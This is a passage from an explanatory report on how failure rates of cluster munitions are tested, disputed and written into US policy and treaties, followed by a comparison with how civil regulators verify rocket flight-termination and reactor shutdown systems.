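The Lebanese sites were mostly hard and stony, so soft ground probably does not explain the many armed duds there. King and colleagues suspect faulty explosive parts in bomblets that armed, landed properly and still did not explode. In some, the delay charge had burned without setting off the bomblet. Leon Springer, who ran the US Army's fuze management office, told an expert meeting in 2007 that these delay charges are very sensitive to ageing. The Lebanese sample is too small and too uniform to separate the effect of age from that of a bad batch.

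### Averages of unlike tests

A single average can hide differences between charges or between new and old ammunition. In March 2006 the British Ministry of Defence combined the 2.3% failure rate from its 2005 trial with the 0.74% from acceptance tests and reported a rate of 1.9%. Acceptance tests cover new purchases, whereas the 2005 trial covered shells the army already held. The 2.3% figure is more relevant to people who live where the army fires its stored shells.

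The average also depends on how many bomblets came from each test. For the average to be 1.9%, about three-quarters of the bomblets must have come from the 2005 trial. If the ministry had carried out more acceptance tests with the same result, its average would have fallen without any improvement in the stored shells.

In April 2007 an MP asked how often the self-destruct mechanism itself failed. According to Battle Updates (2007), which reprinted the exchange, armed forces minister Adam Ingram instead gave the overall failure rate for bomblets, which averaged about 2% in all test and acceptance firings over the life of the shell. That rate is compatible with a mechanism that fails a quarter of the time, because so few bomblets need the mechanism on a test range.

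Lord Dubs had already complained in the House of Lords in December 2006 that the figures kept changing. According to a footnote by the Parliament of Australia (2007), he pointed out that Ingram had given a failure rate of 2% in 2003, a ministry paper had given 1% in 2005, and Ingram had then spoken of a "95 per cent success rate". The last figure may have been the ministry's minimum target for the shell, also 95%, rather than a new test result.

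### Should unarmed duds count?

The M85's claimed hazardous dud rate of 0.06% counts only armed duds. The Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 5* (2007) reports that IMI, which makes the M85, also told an Australian Senate inquiry that newer bomblets had extremely low failure rates and that armies could use them responsibly.

There is a reasonable argument for the narrower count. IMI said that the M85's safety mechanism, the locking pin, "prevents inadvertent arming of duds by manual means". If so, an unarmed dud still needs clearing but is much less likely to kill the person who finds it, and a maker gets no credit for the safer design if armed and unarmed duds are counted alike.

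Germany adopted this approach in 2007, when it proposed that states immediately stop using cluster munitions with a "dangerous dud rate" of 1% or more. In an example from Norwegian People's Aid's slide presentation *"Dangerous dud rate" is misleading*, a test of 5,000 bomblets leaves 350 duds, 35 of them armed. The failure rate is 7%, but the dangerous dud rate is only 0.7%.

In the Norwegian trials, for example, 9 of 9,408 M85 bomblets became armed duds. That is a hazardous dud rate of about 0.1%, a tenth of Germany's proposed limit. Without self-destruct, there would have been 35 armed duds, or 0.37%, so the M85 would still have passed. On a hard test range, then, the German limit would not have required makers to fit a self-destruct mechanism.

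The trials neither disprove nor support IMI's figure of 0.06%. At that rate there should have been five or six armed duds, and nine or more would occur in about one trial in eight.

The narrower count also depends on unarmed duds being safe to disturb. Norway's army and its defence research establishment believed that they were, and set out to prove it with the duds from the 2006 trials. They tested 95 unarmed M85s and 41 unarmed DM1383s, a German bomblet that also has a self-destruct mechanism. Some bomblets went through more than one test. The table gives the share that detonated:

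| Test | M85 | DM1383 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 minutes in a cement mixer | 19.4% (18 of 93) | 35.0% (14 of 40) |
| Drop of 12 metres onto a steel floor, up to three times | 2.4% | 6.3% |
| Bonfire | 9.1% | 16.7% |

The cement mixer was meant to imitate rough handling and transport. Turning, knocks and vibration together apparently moved the locking pin, which the slow rotation could not have done alone. In a separate test, researchers held inert M85s by the ribbon and hit them with a hammer. One light blow could be enough to arm them. King and colleagues add that a curious child could easily open the tab that keeps the locking pin in place.

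Half an hour in a cement mixer is harsher than most of what happens to a dud, and four out of five unarmed M85s went through it without exploding. The drop test is closer to a child throwing a bomblet at a wall, and it set off far fewer. An unarmed dud is therefore probably less dangerous than an armed one. But there were about ten times as many unarmed duds as armed ones, and the mixer set off 18 unarmed M85s, twice as many as the armed M85 duds left by the trials.

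People pick up duds even after warnings. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993), an audit of American bomblets used in the Gulf War, reports that at least 11 members of a US Army medical company collected duds as souvenirs. One officer told the others that the duds were harmless. Some later exploded, killing two members of the company and injuring seven.

The narrower count may be useful to a commander whose troops will cross an area once in vehicles and touch nothing. But it is a poor guide to the danger to farmers and children, and deminers have to deal with every dud. A self-destruct mechanism can make deminers' work harder. An armed M85 has two ways to explode, and its slide locks in place. Deminers therefore cannot push the slide back to make the bomblet safe, as they often do with simpler American types.

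### American rocket bomblets

GAO's audit covers three American bomblets without self-destruct mechanisms: the M42 and M46, which artillery shells carry, and the M77, which rockets carry. The audit shows how much a single type can vary between production lots. The Army required that no more than 5% of the artillery bomblets be duds, and it generally rejected lots that exceeded the limit. GAO estimated average dud rates of 2 to 3.3% from the acceptance tests.

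A 5% dud rate was only a goal for the M77. The project manager said he could not reject rockets with high dud rates because the government supplied the bomblets to the company that built the rockets. More than half of the 133 lots in stock in August 1990 missed the goal. Among lots that the Army sent to the Gulf or kept available, the rates ranged from 2% to 23%. A full launcher load would have left 154 duds at the lowest rate and 1,777 at the highest.

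Temperature was part of the reason. Before firing, testers heated some rockets to 140°F (60°C) and cooled others to −25°F (about −32°C), and many of the lots that missed the goal had been heated or cooled this way. The rockets with the 23% dud rate had been cooled. The Army had not retested them at temperatures like those in the Gulf, where their dud rate could have been much lower. But cold was not the only cause of high dud rates, because the Army had already withdrawn four lots with rates of up to 25% at normal temperatures.

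White Sands Missile Range, where the Army tested the rockets, examined the duds and found that about half had failed because an arming screw had not loosened fully. The M77's ribbon has to shake the screw loose while the bomblet tumbles for 1 to 1.5 seconds after leaving the rocket, because the bomblet then starts to spin in the direction that tightens the screw. About another fifth of the duds had hit the ground at the wrong angle. A self-destruct mechanism like the M85's, which works only after arming, might have destroyed some of the duds that landed at the wrong angle but none of those with a screw that had not loosened fully.

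From 1984 to 1989, half the rocket lots missed the goal, yet the Army did not investigate until December 1989. Officials told GAO they had expected to fight a defensive war against the Soviet Union in Europe, in which American soldiers would not have to enter the areas they had bombarded. The Army then reversed the direction of the screw and expected this change to lower the dud rate by an average of 2.5 percentage points. But production was nearly over, and fewer than 1% of the rockets would contain the new version.

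In March 1992 the project manager suspended lots that were less than 90% reliable at normal temperatures, 88% when hot or 86% when cold. The limits were lenient, but each temperature had its own, so a good result in mild weather could not offset a bad one in the cold. Nearly half the remaining lots still missed the 5% goal. They had cost an estimated $1.5 billion, and the Army had no plans to withdraw them.

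The British government later summarized 15 years of American test data on these rockets as a failure rate of 5 to 10%, depending on the ground and the range (Hansard, 2003). That is more informative than a single average, but it leaves out the variation between lots.

### Could tests be more realistic?

More realistic tests are possible, but no test could cover every condition in which an army might fire. A trial on four kinds of ground, at three temperatures and with two propellant charges would have 24 combinations. Testing 1,000 bomblets in each would take about 490 M85 shells, two and a half times as many as Norway fired in 2006. Norway had about 53,000 shells of its two types, so it could have spared that many. A country with a small stock might not be able to, and the cost would be prohibitive for expensive weapons such as sensor-fuzed munitions, which carry a few bomblets that each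 use sensors to find a target.

Finding the duds would be harder than firing the shells. On gravel, a search team can see most of them. In deep snow, mud or thick undergrowth, the team would have to dig for live explosives and record the state of each fuze without disturbing it. Wind can also interfere with the sensors. Norway stopped its 2006 trials for a day when the wind rose above 20 knots, because the noise made it hard to record the explosions. Springer added that testers cannot reproduce real ageing, though an army can partly make up for this by testing its oldest shells every few years.

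Tests would be much more informative if the maker disabled the impact fuze in the test bomblets, because every bomblet that armed would then depend on its self-destruct mechanism. If the mechanism failed a quarter of the time, a single M85 shell would leave about 12 armed duds. Seven shells could be enough to test the mechanism against a 1% limit, if bomblets from the same shell failed independently. King and colleagues do not mention such a trial.

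Outsiders would also need to see the results. Most makers and governments do not publish their test data or test conditions, and King and colleagues call Norway's openness unusual. They conclude that nobody could reliably check whether a weapon met a legal limit on failures. That is true of the tests they examined, but partly because of secrecy and the choice of ground, both of which governments could change.

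Armies could also measure failure rates after a war, but Østern says that armed forces and manufacturers never do this and leave it to clearance organisations. In 1991 the US Army did not record how many rounds of each type it fired or how many duds they left, so GAO had to rely on acceptance tests and warned that the rates in combat might differ.

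## What became of the 1% limit for cluster munitions?

US export law still limits unexploded bomblets to 1%, and the same limit is one of three options for new US purchases, but no treaty contains it. The Pentagon planned to apply the limit to every cluster munition that US forces used after 2018, but dropped the plan 13 months before the deadline. Norway set itself the same limit but could not show that its shells met it. Norway later led the negotiations for a treaty that bans most cluster munitions, however reliable they are.

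### The US goal of 2001

In a memo dated 10 January 2001, Defense Secretary William Cohen told the US armed services that he wanted future submunitions to work at least 99% of the time. US forces had left large numbers of duds in the Gulf and Kosovo. Cohen worded the figure as a desire and acknowledged that submunitions might do worse in operational conditions. The Pentagon later told Congress in a report that the figure was compulsory for new designs unless they received a waiver. According to Human Rights Watch's *Time to Take Stock*, the policy covered submunitions that went into full production from the 2005 fiscal year and exempted everything the services had already bought.

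The exemption was enormous. In 2004 the Pentagon listed 5.5 million cluster munitions containing about 728.5 million submunitions, according to Landmine Monitor.

The goal also unintentionally discouraged testing outside proving grounds. In the Defense Science Board's *Munitions System Reliability*, a panel of advisers to the Pentagon reported that there were no statistically significant data on munitions outside proving grounds, and that nobody was trying to collect any. The panel partly blamed Cohen's goal. The services measured compliance in production-lot tests, so anyone who tested the same bomblets in a marsh or a wood risked getting a higher failure rate that others would mistake for a violation. A military that tests its own weapons against a limit has a reason to avoid testing them in the conditions where they are most likely to fail.

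The panel also thought that the failure rate is only part of the problem. If better guidance lets an air force destroy a target with a tenth of the munitions, it leaves about a tenth of the duds at the same failure rate. The panel suggested that the Pentagon take this into account when judging compliance.

### The 2008 rule

On 19 June 2008, three weeks after other governments had agreed to ban most cluster munitions, the Pentagon turned the 1% goal into a rule about use. Cluster munitions used after 2018 had to leave less than 1% of their submunitions unexploded, and nobody could waive this requirement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024). Until then, US forces needed a combatant commander's approval to use weapons that exceeded the limit. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Cluster Use Alleged; U.S. Clarifies Policy* adds that the limit would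 also apply to sales and transfers.

The Pentagon judged that only one American design, the CBU-105, met the 1% limit. The CBU-105 is an air-dropped weapon whose submunitions use sensors to find vehicles. The 2004 inventory included 2,885 of them, about one in every 1,900 cluster munitions. Landmine Monitor points out that the rule required the Pentagon to give up more than 99.9% of its stock.

British and Australian officials asked who would verify the 1% rate. The U.S. State Department's *Q&A on New DoD Cluster Munitions Policy* (2008) answered that each armed service would verify the rate for its own weapons. The services also had to assess how many duds their weapons left in actual use and act to correct the rate if it was too high. These assessments would have supplied the field data that the Defense Science Board had found missing, although no outsider would have checked them.

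The United States had few opportunities to collect such data. It last used cluster munitions on a large scale in Iraq in 2003. Its only known use between then and 2018 was an attack in Yemen in December 2009, when it fired at least five cruise missiles carrying 166 bomblets each. Duds from that attack later killed four more civilians and wounded 13.

The limit did affect what the Army bought. In December 2008 the Army decided to stop buying a bomblet warhead for its guided rockets because up to 5% of the bomblets were duds. It has since bought a warhead developed to replace cluster munitions. Landmine Monitor reported in 2018 that the United States had not budgeted for producing new cluster munitions for its own forces since 2007. Textron, which made the CBU-105, announced in 2016 that it was ending production, citing falling orders and the political difficulty of getting foreign sales approved.

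### The 2017 reversal

On 30 November 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan cancelled the deadline. Combatant commanders can still approve weapons that exceed the 1% limit, in extreme situations and to meet immediate needs in war. The services keep their old cluster munitions until they have enough better ones, and the policy sets no date for replacing them.

New purchases still have to meet a standard, but there are now three ways to do so. A cluster munition qualifies if it satisfies at least one of these criteria, which Landmine Monitor reproduces from the memo:

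- **Criterion a:** "Not more than one percent of submunitions or submunition warheads" may "fail to detonate". The count starts once they are "properly dispensed from the non-reusable canister or delivery body".
- **Criterion b:** Each submunition has four features, listed below.
- **Criterion c:** The Convention on Cluster Munitions did not prohibit the munition on the day the Pentagon issued the policy.

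The four features in criterion b are:

1. The submunition needs an internal power source to arm and detonate, and is "not designed to be detonated by mechanical means alone".
2. It has at least one automatic, electronic self-destruct mechanism in addition to its primary arming and detonation mechanism.
3. If it arms but neither detonates nor self-destructs, it is "rendered inoperable in 15 minutes or less" because an essential component, such as its power source, has run out for good.
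4. If it never arms, it "cannot be subsequently armed or detonated by incidental handling, contact, or movement".

Criterion b contains no percentage. If a shell scatters 100 submunitions and five are armed duds, its 5% failure rate is too high for criterion a, but it can still qualify under criterion b if the batteries in all five duds go flat within 15 minutes.

This alternative is defensible, because a dud that has lost its only power source is much less dangerous than an armed M85, which needs no battery. The fourth feature also addresses the problem Norway found when a cement mixer set off 19% of its unarmed M85 duds. But the criterion applies to "each" submunition, and no finite test can show that a mechanism never fails. In practice the Pentagon must decide how many failures to tolerate, and the criterion gives no permitted rate, sample size or confidence level.

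Criterion a also leaves out submunitions whose shell fails to open properly. At one M85 site in Lebanon, excluding them lowered the calculated dud rate from 25% to about 12%.

Supporters argued that the old deadline would have disarmed US forces before replacements were ready. Shanahan and Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, said US forces needed the existing weapons to prepare for a possible war with North Korea. In *Pentagon Eases Restrictions on Cluster Munitions*, Ryan Boone, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, called the new policy a stop-gap that avoided a "self-imposed capability gap" and mostly kept to the 2008 memo, including the 1% rate. The new policy did keep that rate, but the 2008 memo was mainly meant to stop the use of weapons that exceeded it. Senator Patrick Leahy, who had campaigned for the United States to join the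 ban, said the Pentagon could not be relied on to keep its commitment.

### The 1% condition in export law

Congress had meanwhile put the limit into law. Since December 2007 its annual spending acts have prohibited the sale or transfer of cluster munitions, with two conditions for an exception. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Guidance on the Sale of Cluster Munitions* (2011) quotes the version then in force:

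- The submunitions, "after arming, do not result in more than 1 percent unexploded ordnance", and this must be true "across the range of intended operational environments".
- The buyer agrees to use the weapons only against clearly defined military targets, and never where civilians are known to be present or normally live.

The export law and criterion a of the 2017 policy can give opposite answers for the same weapon. In Norway's 2006 trials, 104 of 9,408 M85 bomblets were duds, but 95 of those had never armed. On a plain reading, the words "after arming" exclude these 95:

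| Rule | Bomblets counted | Duds counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 purchase policy, criterion a | 9,408 | 104 | 1.11% |
| US export law | 9,313 | 9 | 0.10% |

The M85's failure rate is above the limit in the first row and well below it in the second. The export law is stricter about conditions, though. If an army intends to use a bomblet in mud, snow or woodland, a trial on one gravel range cannot show that it works there.

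In 2011 the agency told US officials that only the CBU-105 family complied. The United States agreed to sell these weapons to several countries, including India and Saudi Arabia. A Saudi-led coalition then used them in Yemen, where Human Rights Watch documented six cases in 2015 and 2016. In at least three of the attacks, some submunitions stayed in their canisters or landed without exploding.

Human Rights Watch concluded that the CBU-105 had exceeded the 1% limit. It clearly had at those sites, since the weapon carries so few submunitions that a single failure is more than 1% of them. The evidence about its average failure rate is weaker, because investigators are more likely to hear about attacks that leave duds. But the failures do cast doubt on the claim that the weapon met the limit in every intended environment.

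### Setting the condition aside for Ukraine

On 7 July 2023 the Biden administration announced it would send Ukraine 155-millimetre cluster shells that did not meet the 1% limit. Ukraine was running short of ordinary artillery shells, and its allies could not make enough. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, said hundreds of thousands of the cluster shells were available.

The administration sent them under section 614 of the Foreign Assistance Act, which allows a president to provide aid regardless of certain other laws after determining that it is important to US security. The first use covered up to $122 million in aid. The State Department told Congress that the export condition would otherwise have applied. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 276 to 147 against an amendment to stop the transfers. According to the Congressional Research Service, by late November 2024 the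 administration had used section 614, or announced that it would, at least nine more times.

Kahl said that fewer than 2.35% of the bomblets would fail to explode, and that the Pentagon had demonstrated this in five comprehensive tests between 1998 and 2020. The limit in the law is 1%, so even this figure was too high to satisfy it. Clearance specialists have frequently reported failure rates of 10 to 30% for cluster munitions. One common American shell, the M864, holds 72 bomblets, so 100,000 of these shells would scatter 7.2 million:

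| Failure rate | Origin | Duds from 100,000 shells |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Limit in US export law | 72,000 |
| 2.35% | Pentagon's maximum | 169,200 |
| 10% | Low end of clearance reports | 720,000 |
| 30% | High end of clearance reports | 2,160,000 |

The Pentagon's figure is believable as a test result, since GAO had estimated average dud rates of 2 to 3.3% from acceptance tests of American artillery bomblets. It is much less convincing as a forecast for Ukraine, because soft ground and vegetation cause more failures. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the five tests, so outsiders cannot see how many bomblets it fired, on what ground, or whether it counted unarmed duds. The clearance figures don't measure the dud rate of these shells in Ukraine either, because they come from other wars and many types of bomblet.

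The administration also made arguments for the transfer that were not about the failure rate but may justify accepting more duds. Russia had already scattered tens of millions of bomblets in Ukraine, by Kahl's estimate. The Ukrainian government was defending its own citizens and promised in writing not to fire the shells into populated urban areas.

Ukraine also promised to record where it used the shells and to give those areas priority for clearance. If it recorded how many shells it fired as well, clearance teams could calculate a reliable combat failure rate. Missing firing records made that difficult in Kuwait and Lebanon. No such rate appears to be public yet.

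### Norway's limit

Norway took its own 1% limit more seriously. When the 2006 trials failed to prove that its shells met the limit, the government extended its moratorium on them, in effect putting the burden of proof on the army.

In 2007 Norway began negotiations for a ban outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where talks had made little progress. After the ban was agreed, Norway offered to destroy the American cluster shells stored on its territory along with its own. There were about 5,000 American shells, according to a US cable. A Norwegian official quoted by Landmine Monitor said the United States removed them instead, in the spring of 2010.

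### A treaty without a percentage

Governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin on 30 May 2008, and it took effect on 1 August 2010. It prohibits its members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring cluster munitions, and contains no permitted failure rate. Instead, Article 2(2)(c) exempts a munition with submunitions if it has all of these characteristics:

1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
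2. Each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms.
3. Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
4. Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
5. Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The treaty requires all five features, although the Congressional Research Service summary suggests that an electronic safeguard may be enough by itself. The M85 has none of them. Its shell holds 49 bomblets, each bomblet weighs about 290 grams and has no sensor, and the self-destruct mechanism burns a chemical delay charge. Even the CBU-105 fails the first requirement, which is to have fewer than ten submunitions, because the Pentagon's inventory lists it with ten.

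The BONUS, a Swedish artillery shell that carries two target-seeking submunitions, does meet the treaty's rules. The US Army ordered 1,250 of the shells in 2018 for $71 million, although the United States refuses to join the treaty.

An outsider can check most of the exemption's criteria with a few sample weapons and their technical documents, by counting and weighing the submunitions and looking for the electronics. Showing a 1% failure rate requires testing at least 299 submunitions, and many more if the rate has to hold on several kinds of ground.

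Having a mechanism does not guarantee that it works, so under this approach an exempt weapon could fail 20% of the time and remain legal. However, the small number of submunitions in each exempt weapon limits how many duds it can leave. If an army fires 100 BONUS shells and 20% of the submunitions fail, 40 duds remain. The same number of M85 shells would leave 49 duds at the advertised maximum of 1%, and about 490 at the 10% rate found in Lebanon.

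### The protocol that failed in 2011

The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel did not join the Dublin treaty. All six have joined the CCW's landmine protocol, and supporters of a CCW protocol on cluster munitions hoped it could bind them to restrictions short of a ban.

The chair's text of June 2011, the United Nations' *Draft Protocol on cluster munitions* (2011), divided the weapons by age and design:

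| Cluster munitions | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Made before 1980 | Banned at once |
| Made since 1980, with at least one safeguard | Allowed indefinitely |
| Made since 1980, with no more than 1% unexploded | Allowed indefinitely |
| Other types made since 1980 | Banned, but countries could defer this for 8 years, then 4 more |

The draft's 1% limit applied only to weapons that did not rely on a safeguard. A safeguard could be a self-destruct or self-neutralization mechanism, a self-deactivating feature, or a second way of setting off the submunition that worked as a self-destruct mechanism. It had to "effectively ensure" that duds would no longer function, but the draft gave no number for this. The M85 could therefore have stayed in use because of its self-destruct mechanism, whatever its failure rate. The draft also made exceptions for a few specialised types, such as weapons against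 ships and runways.

The limit covered unexploded ordnance "after dispersal", across the range of intended environments. This included unarmed duds, which made the limit stricter than the US export law. But the draft set no sample size or confidence level, and no outsider had the right to test a weapon.

Early drafts listed weapons within the 1% limit as permitted exceptions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munition Coalition Analysis of CCW Draft Protocol VI on Cluster Munitions* (2011). In September 2010 the chair's text, the United Nations' *Draft Protocol on cluster munitions* (2010), exempted these weapons from the protocol entirely, as a concession to the United States. In November 2011 the negotiators returned them to the list of permitted weapons. The final text, the United Nations' *Draft Protocol on Cluster Munitions* (2011) of 23 November, also required countries that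 relied on the limit to report how they had established the rate. The 1996 landmine protocol does not require this. A published method would have let outsiders criticise a test on hard gravel, for example, even if they could not repeat it.

Human Rights Watch welcomed the reporting duty but objected that failure rates are always much lower in tests than in combat. The conference ended that month without agreement, and the CCW still has no protocol on cluster munitions.

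### A percentage or a ban?

Supporters of a percentage limit argue that it rewards improvement. A maker that cuts its dud rate from 5% to below 1% can keep selling, whereas the Dublin treaty bans a small bomblet even if it almost never fails. The benefit could be large. Israel fired perhaps four million bomblets into Lebanon in 2006. A 25% failure rate, which the clearance centre thought realistic, would have left a million duds, while a true rate of 1% would have left 40,000.

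Opponents cite the same figure of 40,000 duds to show that even a weapon within the limit can contaminate a country. They also doubt that armies would achieve 1% in war. Mark Hiznay, a weapons specialist at Human Rights Watch, told the news agency IPS that 1% might be possible in perfect laboratory conditions, but field rates were "invariably higher" than the official claims (Common Dreams, *Cluster Bomb Treaty's Moral Force May Deter US*, 2008). The M85 results from Lebanon support him. At a 10% failure rate, four million bomblets would leave 400,000 duds.

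The American experience gives only limited support to the argument about rewards. The 1% limit worked almost like a ban on buying new cluster munitions. It pushed the Army away from a rocket warhead with a 5% dud rate and towards an alternative to cluster munitions, rather than towards better bomblets.

A percentage limit might also keep the biggest users inside a treaty. The United States told CCW delegates that the proposed protocol's ban on weapons made before 1980 would cover about two million of its more than six million cluster munitions. The Dublin treaty does not require it to destroy any. But the Arms Control Association's *Too Little, Too Late* argued that the protocol would legitimize dangerous weapons for years and undermine the stronger treaty. Human Rights Watch (2011) called the 1% clause "unverifiable" because it relied on a "claimed (not confirmed)" failure rate.

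The objection about verification is right about the draft protocol, which gave outsiders no right to choose the shells and the ground for a test, but it is too strong as a general rule. Norway's trials showed that a government can test thousands of bomblets and publish the result, and outsiders could have made those choices.

Later events have strengthened the case for a binding protocol somewhat. In 2011 the United States already planned to give up nearly all its cluster munitions by the end of 2018, which made the protocol's long deferral look pointless. But that plan was only Pentagon policy, and the Pentagon later cancelled it with a memo. The protocol would also have restricted transfers from the start. The shells sent to Ukraine had no self-destruct mechanism and had failure rates above 1% even by the Pentagon's figures, so the protocol would probably have prohibited that transfer,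 unless an older security agreement covered some of the shells.

### Lithuania's withdrawal and a new American shell

Lithuania's parliament voted to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 18 July 2024, and the withdrawal took effect in March 2025. The defence minister argued that a country preparing to defend itself should not announce which weapons it would refuse to use. Lithuania was the first country to leave a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Critics warned that others would follow, and five countries, including Lithuania, have since left the Mine Ban Treaty. All five cited the threat from Russia, so Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munitions convention may not have caused the later ones.

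Under the 1996 landmine protocol, at most 10% of Lithuania's scattered antipersonnel mines may now fail to self-destruct, but no treaty limits how many of its bomblets may fail. If Lithuania buys cluster munitions from the United States, the 1% condition in US export law applies unless a president sets it aside again.

The US Army has a new 155-millimetre cluster shell, the XM1208, designed to leave less than 1% of its submunitions unexploded. The Army does not appear to have published how many submunitions it tested, how many failed, what ground they landed on, or whether it counted unarmed duds as failures. Without these details, the 1% figure is only a design target.

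To show with 95% confidence that a submunition meets the 1% limit, the Army would have to test at least 299 without a failure, or 897 if it wanted separate results for hard ground, mud and snow. A submunition with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass the 299-submunition test only about 22% of the time, so the Army has good reason to fire many more.

Under the 2017 policy, the Army can buy the XM1208 without proving the 1% rate if each submunition has the four features required by criterion b. For a member of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, the shell would be legal only if it met all five design requirements, even with a proven rate of 0.1%.

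## How do civil regulators check that a shutdown system will work?

Civil regulators review a shutdown system's design and the tests of its components, require operators to keep testing the system in service, and investigate when it fails. They rely on these checks because they rarely see enough tests of the complete system to know its failure rate. US rules for rockets and reactors and the main international standard for industrial plants all roughly follow this approach. Outsiders can check far more under them than under the 1996 landmine protocol, but none of them requires operators to show a failure rate for software.

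### Rockets: 99.9% at 95% confidence

A flight termination system destroys a rocket, or stops its engines, if the rocket strays from its safe path. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria* bases the required reliability on how much harm a stray rocket could do. If any foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.01 casualties on average in areas the operator does not control, the onboard equipment must have a "design reliability of 0.999 at 95 percent confidence". Any ground equipment must separately meet the same standard. If the onboard and ground equipment each fail once in 1,000 demands, a system that needs both fails almost twice in 1,000.

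If the worst foreseeable failure would cause between 0.001 and 0.01 casualties on average, a less reliable system is enough. The regulation doesn't specify how reliable it must be, but *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), a draft guide from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), proposed 90% reliability at 95% confidence. According to the FAA (2026), all US launch licensing now comes under these rules.

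Showing 99.9% reliability directly would take 2,995 firings of complete systems without a failure, so companies calculate reliability instead. An earlier version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), required a statistically valid model that accurately represented the system. The current version requires the company to submit its reliability analyses, test plans and a diagram of every subsystem.

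Testing parts separately saves many trials, as it would with a mine's timer and battery. Suppose a rocket carries two identical chains of equipment, either of which can destroy it, and one chain passes all 99 of its tests. At 95% confidence, each chain fails at most 3% of the time, so both fail together at most 0.09% of the time if their failures are independent.

Much of the detailed engineering guidance comes from RCC 319-25, a standard that the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center publishes for US government launch ranges. To make it more plausible that the system's two chains are independent, the standard requires that no single fault can stop the system from working. Each chain needs its own power source, cables and connectors, and engineers should mount the chains as far apart as possible.

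The standard also makes up for small samples by testing components under harsher conditions than they should meet in flight:

- Sample electronic components go through at least 24 temperature cycles, over a range of at least −34°C to 71°C.
- The device that arms the explosive must still work after a 1.8-metre fall onto a steel plate, and after switching between safe and armed 1,000 times.
- The battery must be able to supply 150% of the firing current, for ten times as long as the explosive needs.

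Margins also reduce the number of explosives that engineers have to test. Engineers first estimate the energy at which a detonator would fire 99.9% of the time, at 95% confidence, usually by testing a few dozen detonators at energies close to the threshold and fitting a curve to the results. For one common type, the circuit must then store at least 150% of the voltage needed to deliver that energy. This method needs far fewer than 2,995 detonators, but it depends on the curve being accurate well beyond most of the data.

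A company that follows the standard does not have to prove the 99.9% figure separately. The requirement "will be considered met through compliance with this document", which means following the design rules, testing the components and testing the whole system before flight. The figure is therefore closer to a design target than a measured reliability. The FAA's draft guide treats its 90% figure the same way, although demonstrating 90% directly would take only 29 tests with no failures.

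Unlike the landmine protocol, the standard specifies who checks that its requirements are met. Safety staff at the launch range review the design, attend tests and can refuse approval. They also control the termination system during the countdown and flight. They can grant waivers, but the company has to justify each one and explain how it will eventually comply.

### Starship's delayed break-up

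SpaceX's Starship veered off course on its first full test flight, on 20 April 2023. Its automatic flight safety system issued a destruct command, but the rocket broke up only "after an unexpected delay", as the FAA (2023) wrote to the company. Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk put the delay at nearly a minute.

According to the launch ranges' standard, most ranges accept a delay of up to a quarter of a second between the command and the termination action. This limit does not include the time the rocket takes to break up. SpaceX said that all the detonators fired as expected. If so, the weak point was the effect of the explosion on the rocket, and the electronics and explosives could have passed every component test. A bench test of a detonator does not show whether the charges are powerful enough to break up a particular vehicle in flight.

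The 99.9% rule has no time limit of its own, so it is not obvious whether a minute's delay counts as a failure. It should, because a rocket can travel a long way towards a populated area in a minute. A system that just met the rule would have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing the first time it was needed, so Starship's delay is strong evidence that its system was less reliable than the rule requires, even though it comes from a single flight.

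The FAA classified the flight as a mishap. Its rules require a launch company to report a mishap within 24 hours, or immediately if someone dies or is seriously injured, and to send a written report within five days. SpaceX led the investigation under FAA oversight, with observers from NASA and the National Transportation Safety Board. The investigation led to 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the flight safety system.

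SpaceX's licence covered only one launch. Before Starship could fly again, the company had to show that it had made the changes, and the FAA had to modify the licence. A separate environmental review also had to finish before the next flight, in November 2023. The investigation was not fully independent, but the FAA could keep the rocket on the ground until it was satisfied.

### Reactors: two failures in four days

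A pressurized water reactor shuts down when its control rods drop into the core, which engineers call a scram or trip. Electrically powered mechanisms hold the rods up. Their power runs through two circuit breakers in series, so the rods fall if either one opens. The design is fail-safe in that a power cut also drops the rods, but the breakers cannot trip the reactor if both stick closed.

Automatic shutdown failed twice at Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, on 22 and 25 February 1983. Both times the system sent a shutdown signal, but neither breaker opened, and operators shut the reactor down by hand. The second time, they did so 25 seconds later, according to the plant's report in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Licensee Event Report* (1983). The manual control worked because it also used a different relay to open the same breakers.

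The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to poorly maintained parts that should have opened the breakers when the automatic signal arrived. The two breakers backed each other up, but poor maintenance could disable both. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* adds that the breakers had had problems as recently as 9 January. Workers then applied an unapproved lubricant, which may have made the breakers stick.

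*Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* notes that operators elsewhere had already reported cases in which one of a pair of these breakers failed. A single failure is evidence about the risk that both will fail, particularly if the same people maintain both breakers. But these failures were easy to treat as minor, because each time the other breaker presumably worked and the reactor shut down.

Nobody noticed the first double failure at the time. According to an account published by the NRC, the investigation concentrated on the manual shutdown and a related electrical fault. The operators restarted the reactor, and the breakers failed again at 12% power. Failure reporting works only if somebody checks which part of the system caused the shutdown.

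On the day of the second failure, the NRC issued *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), which required action on the breakers at every operating pressurized water reactor in the country. The NRC also made Salem resolve a list of problems before it could restart. According to Houston's *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1*, the plant's owner proposed to test the automatic release on each breaker every 31 days by simulating a shutdown signal. The simulated signal matters because a test using the manual control could have passed while the automatic release was still stuck.

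### A rule without a number

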